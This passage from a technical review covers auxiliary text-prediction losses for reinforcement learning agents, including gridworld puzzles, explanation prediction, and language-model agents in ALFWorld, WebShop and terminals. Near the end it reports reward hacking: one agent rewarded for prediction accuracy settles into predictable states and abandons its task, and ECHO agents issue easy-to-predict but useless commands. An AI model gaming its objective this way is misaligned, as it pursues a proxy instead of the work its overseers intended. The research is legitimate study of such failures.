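|---|---|---|
| Easy | Reach or hold an object that is already on the grid | Both agents did about equally well |
| Medium | Create the goal object by walking to or picking up other objects, then reach or hold it | STRAT did better on all 15 |
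| Hard | Create an object in the same way, then put one object beside another | STRAT did better on about 40%, and neither agent solved the rest |
| Hardest | Line up two objects to create one that the goal requires | Both agents failed |

Reward alone was enough on the easy puzzles. On the hardest ones, the agents probably almost never completed the sequence that earns a reward. Better features alone can't fix that, because the text loss doesn't reward exploration.

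*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that have to infer a hidden state. Training them to predict the true state added almost nothing on simple tasks, where PPO already recovered that state. It helped more on complex tasks and with a weaker learning algorithm. In another experiment, agents received an extra observation channel on a task where PPO struggled. Agents that also had to predict the channel reached a reward of 0.93, compared with 0.90 for agents that only observed it, so the extra input accounted for most of the result. Prediction made a larger difference under conditions unlike those in training, raising the reward from 0.61 to 0.80.

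### Which lines helped

Nasir and colleagues tested shorter descriptions on two medium puzzles. On one, predicting only the goal and subgoal gave an average return of about 0.1, little better than plain PPO. Predicting only the position and last action worked well, as did predicting everything except the last action, but leaving out only the position made the agent much worse. The second puzzle gave similar results, except that the full description had a lower average return than the two successful shorter ones. These results suggest that position and last action can be enough, although the researchers conclude that complex tasks need all five lines.

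Predicting the goal probably helped so little because the goal never changes. Each agent seems to have trained on a single puzzle, so the head could memorize the goal line without using the encoder. The subgoal changes only when the agent completes a stage, which a struggling agent rarely does. The position changes with almost every move, and the agent often can't infer it from a single view, so predicting it trains the memory to keep track of movement.

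Progress labels based on the shortest path or on straight-line distance worked about as well as labels from the value estimates, and sometimes better.

The researchers also probed the agents' representations during training. They trained each probe on a small part of the data, scored it on the next part, and repeated this with more and more data. This method favours information that a probe can learn to extract from few examples. The current subgoal became easier to extract from STRAT's representation but not from PPO's, which is unsurprising because STRAT trains on that label. The same happened for whether the target object was in view, which is more informative because the description doesn't mention this.

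They also measured effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a representation uses. It is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all singular values. Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4. The effective rank collapsed in PPO but not in STRAT. However, the researchers note that it also rises when an agent learns to complete the task, so STRAT's success may partly explain the difference.

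### Does the text show what the agent believes?

Nasir and colleagues describe the predicted text as a readable account of the agent's beliefs. This is true in the limited sense that the text can indicate what information the agent's memory contains, because the head learns to predict the description from that memory. The text can also express uncertainty, as the depth bands did in the mazes.

However, a correct description doesn't show that the policy uses that information, and neither does a successful probe. An agent could describe its goal correctly and still walk towards the wrong object, and training would not penalise the mismatch. The agent that learned to predict only its goal and subgoal still failed most of the time. The labels also describe the true state of the puzzle, not any mistaken assumption that might be behind the agent's behaviour. The progress word is an exception, because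 its label comes from the agent's own value estimates.

A stronger test would be to alter the part of the memory that encodes the subgoal and check whether the agent pursues a different one. Bush and colleagues ran a similar test on plans in Sokoban, but Nasir and colleagues report no such test.

### Explaining the odd one out

STRAT's text describes the agent's situation. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) trained agents to predict text that also explains why a choice was right or wrong.

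The agent enters a room with four objects and has to choose the one that is unique in some way. In the 2D version, the objects differ in colour, shape, texture and position. If one object is green and the other three are purple, for example, the values of the other features come in pairs, such as two triangles and two pentagons. The agent therefore has to compare all four objects, because any of them can look unique until the agent has seen the rest.

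When the agent is next to an object, the environment generates text listing the object's properties. After the agent makes a choice, the environment generates an explanation of the outcome, such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". A small LSTM head learns to produce these sentences from the agent's memory. The agent never receives them as input.

Agents trained to predict explanations chose correctly 91.3% of the time in 2D and 92.7% in a 3D version. Without explanations, agents reached 61.9% in 2D and 29.5% in 3D, where the result was close to the 25% expected from guessing. All the 2D agents in this comparison also learned to reconstruct the image, which provides far more data per step than a sentence does, so a dense training signal alone wasn't enough.

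The 2D agents trained without explanations mostly learned the easy features. They solved the task when the unique feature was position, partly solved it when the feature was colour, and generally failed when it was shape or texture. When Lampinen and colleagues used only position and colour, explanations gave no advantage.

The content of the text mattered. Randomly chosen explanations unrelated to the room didn't help. Explanations that described the room but ignored what the agent was doing helped in the basic task, though learning was much slower. Giving the agent explanations as inputs didn't help, and it interfered with learning when the same text was also a prediction target, probably because the agent could copy it.

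### Choosing between features that fit equally well

Lampinen and colleagues ran an experiment that shows whether an auxiliary task changes what an agent eventually learns or only how soon it learns it. Most experiments in earlier sections leave this question open.

During training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture. An agent could earn full reward by attending to any one of them. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, so the agent's choice showed which feature it had learned to use. Some agents trained without explanations, and others with explanations that mentioned only one feature.

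| Feature | Choices based on it, no explanations | Choices based on it, explanations of that feature |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

The training reward was the same in every condition and didn't favor one feature over another, so more training on it couldn't have taught the agent to use texture. The auxiliary loss changed which rule the agent learned, not just how fast it learned. This is the most direct evidence of such an effect among the cases here, although it comes from three runs per condition in one simple environment.

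The result also shows a risk, because the designer chose which feature the explanations mentioned, and explanations of an irrelevant feature would presumably have influenced the agent just as strongly.

Explanations also helped agents learn to experiment. In this task, a single feature (colour, shape or texture) determined the reward, and it changed from episode to episode. In each of the first three rounds, the agent could use a magic wand to change one feature of an object and then select an object, earning 1 point if that object was unique in the feature that determined the reward. The fourth round was worth 10 points, and the wand no longer worked. On the harder levels, agents trained to predict explanations succeeded 90.5% of the time, compared with 24.6% for agents trained without them. The explanations named the decisive feature, but the agent only predicted them and never received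 them as input, so it still had to discover the feature through its own experiments.

### Language models that predict replies before reinforcement learning

A language-model agent acts by writing text, such as a command or a web search, and the environment replies with more text. Training the model to predict that reply is forward prediction with an unsupervised target. Unlike the agents described so far, the model predicts replies and chooses actions with the same output layer, so the auxiliary loss updates every weight the policy uses.

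Some researchers train a model to predict the environment's replies in a separate stage before reinforcement learning. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) start from expert demonstrations, and at each step they also try other actions and record what happens. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, this turned 21,031 expert steps into 189,279 examples. The model first learns to predict the outcomes and then to imitate the expert. The baseline uses the same total number of updates for imitation alone.

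The extra stage helped all three models in all eight environments, but the gains varied widely. In WebShop, a simulated shop, it raised one model's success rate from 41.8% to 60.2%. On a question-answering task, the gains ranged from 0.9 to 3.3 points.

In two of the environments, the advantage remained after reinforcement learning with the same settings and number of steps. The table gives success rates after this training.

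| Model | WebShop, imitation first | WebShop, prediction and imitation first | ALFWorld, imitation first | ALFWorld, prediction and imitation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion weights | 82.0% | 92.2% | 92.2% | 97.7% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 84.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% | 96.9% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 80.5% | 91.4% | 93.8% | 97.7% |

A later paper, *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), reproduced the method on ALFWorld with the Qwen model and found a much smaller gain before reinforcement learning. Prediction followed by imitation reached 83.1%, compared with 82.5% for imitation alone. This difference is well within the variation between runs.

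The same paper tested prediction without expert demonstrations. Training the model to reproduce replies word for word lowered its success rate from 13.0% to 2.8%. After reinforcement learning it reached 80.4%, no better than the 81.0% from reinforcement learning alone. In an alternative method, the model reasons before predicting and is rewarded if its prediction is close in meaning to the real reply, as measured with a separate model that turns texts into vectors. Agents that started with this training reached 87.9% after reinforcement learning. Exact wording therefore seems to be a poor target, at least without expert data to restore the model's ability to act.

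The next reply may also omit what the agent most needs to know. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) proposes training the agent on state descriptions it writes itself. Compared with predicting the next observation, this improved success rates by up to 6.3 points in one environment and 6.2 in another.

### Predicting replies during reinforcement learning

Other researchers train on both losses at once. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, did this for agents that work in a computer terminal. Their main loss comes from GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models, which makes several attempts at the same task and computes the advantage of attempt i as

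Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R).

If all attempts at a task fail, every return is 0 and GRPO provides no training signal. The terminal's replies still show what each command did, so ECHO adds the cross-entropy on these replies to the GRPO loss, with a weight of 0.05. This requires no extra attempts, because the model already processes the replies when it computes the main loss.

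On the benchmark TerminalBench-2.0, the success rate rose from 2.70% to 5.17% for a model with 8 billion weights and from 5.17% to 10.79% for one with 14 billion. Each agent tried each of the 89 tasks five times, so the smaller model succeeded 23 times instead of 12. On 100 held-out tasks similar to the training tasks, the success rate rose from 54.9% to 63.7%, a smaller relative gain but one based on more successes. A model that had first learned from about 15,000 expert demonstrations barely improved on TerminalBench-2.0, from 7.64% to 7.87%.

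Shrivastava and colleagues also tried turning off the reward and continuing to train on reply prediction alone. At the best point in this extra training, success had risen by 3.8 to 10.0 points on three sets of tasks and fallen by 3.9 on a fourth. On the two harder sets that improved, they trained only on attempts whose commands were all valid, because the model might otherwise mainly learn to predict its own errors.

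*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin et al., 2026) argues that cross-entropy puts too much weight on text nobody could predict, such as product codes. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to that token's score has size 1 − p. The paper's method, PaW, uses the loss 1 − p instead, whose gradient has size p(1 − p). For a product code token with p = 0.01, the gradient is 0.0099 instead of 0.99. PaW also ignores tokens with p above 0.2 and reduces the weight of the auxiliary loss as the agent's return improves.

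PaW raised the success rate of a small model from 70.0% to 77.9% on ALFWorld and from 60.6% to 68.6% on WebShop, averaged over three runs. Ordinary cross-entropy did worse than no auxiliary loss, at 68.5% and 57.2%. But the two losses differ in strength as well as form. On every token that PaW trains on, its gradient is at most a fifth as large as cross-entropy's. Cross-entropy might also have worked with a smaller weight, which would fit ECHO's success with a weight of 0.05.

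PaW's largest gain came where reinforcement learning had almost nothing to learn from. On WebShop, one model reached 4.0% with GRPO alone and 62.2% with PaW.

### Does it matter what the text says?

Lu and colleagues also trained agents on the wrong replies. Wang (2026) ran a similar test in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, in which the model predicted a short description of the next observation, and got the opposite result.

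| Auxiliary target | Lu and colleagues, ALFWorld | Lu and colleagues, WebShop | Wang, ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 60.6% | 44.1% |
| True text | 77.9% | 68.6% | 59.5% |
| True texts, shuffled | 72.2% | 61.2% | 74.7% |
| Random text | 69.8% | 60.8% | 87.1% |

Wang averages three runs each for no target and true text and two for shuffled text, but has only one run for random text, so the ranking of the false targets is uncertain. Still, shuffled text beat true text in both comparisons between runs with the same random seed. Extra training on the main task alone barely helped, reaching 48.6%, so more updates alone do not explain the gain. Wang concludes that the auxiliary update acts as a regulariser. Caruana similarly found that a pure-noise output can sometimes improve a network.

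The difference between the two loss functions may explain the disagreement. Wang used cross-entropy, which produces large updates on improbable tokens. PaW's loss produces very small updates on them, and random text consists almost entirely of such tokens. Lu and colleagues' random targets may therefore have had little effect on the model, in which case their control couldn't have shown a benefit from training on arbitrary text. Neither paper tests this explanation. Lampinen and colleagues also used cross-entropy and found no benefit from irrelevant explanations, but their agents started without any knowledge of language.

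Wang also compared the auxiliary loss with a reward for the same predictions. At each step, the agent earned a small reward if its prediction was more accurate than the one before. Success fell to 0.7%, while prediction accuracy reached 100%. The agent had settled into situations where it could predict everything. This is the opposite of the failure seen in curious agents, which kept watching a television because it was unpredictable.

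The cause is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If four attempts all fail and their prediction rewards are 0, 0, 0.01 and 0.01, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.005, so the advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1. Making the prediction rewards ten times smaller leaves the advantages unchanged. Whenever every attempt fails, a tiny bonus has as much influence as a real success would. Without the division, the agent reached 52.9%, but an agent trained in the same way with no prediction reward reached 57.9%.

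Predicting text can still harm training when it is used as a loss instead of a reward. With a model of 8 billion parameters, Wang's auxiliary loss on true text drove the success rate to zero in two of three runs, while the third reached 85.0%, compared with 45.0% without the loss. One of the failed runs had reached 71.9% before it collapsed. Halving the loss weight prevented the collapse in the one run where Wang tried it. Shrivastava and colleagues saw a similar problem in ECHO at a loss weight of 0.2, four times their usual setting, when some agents began issuing commands whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task.
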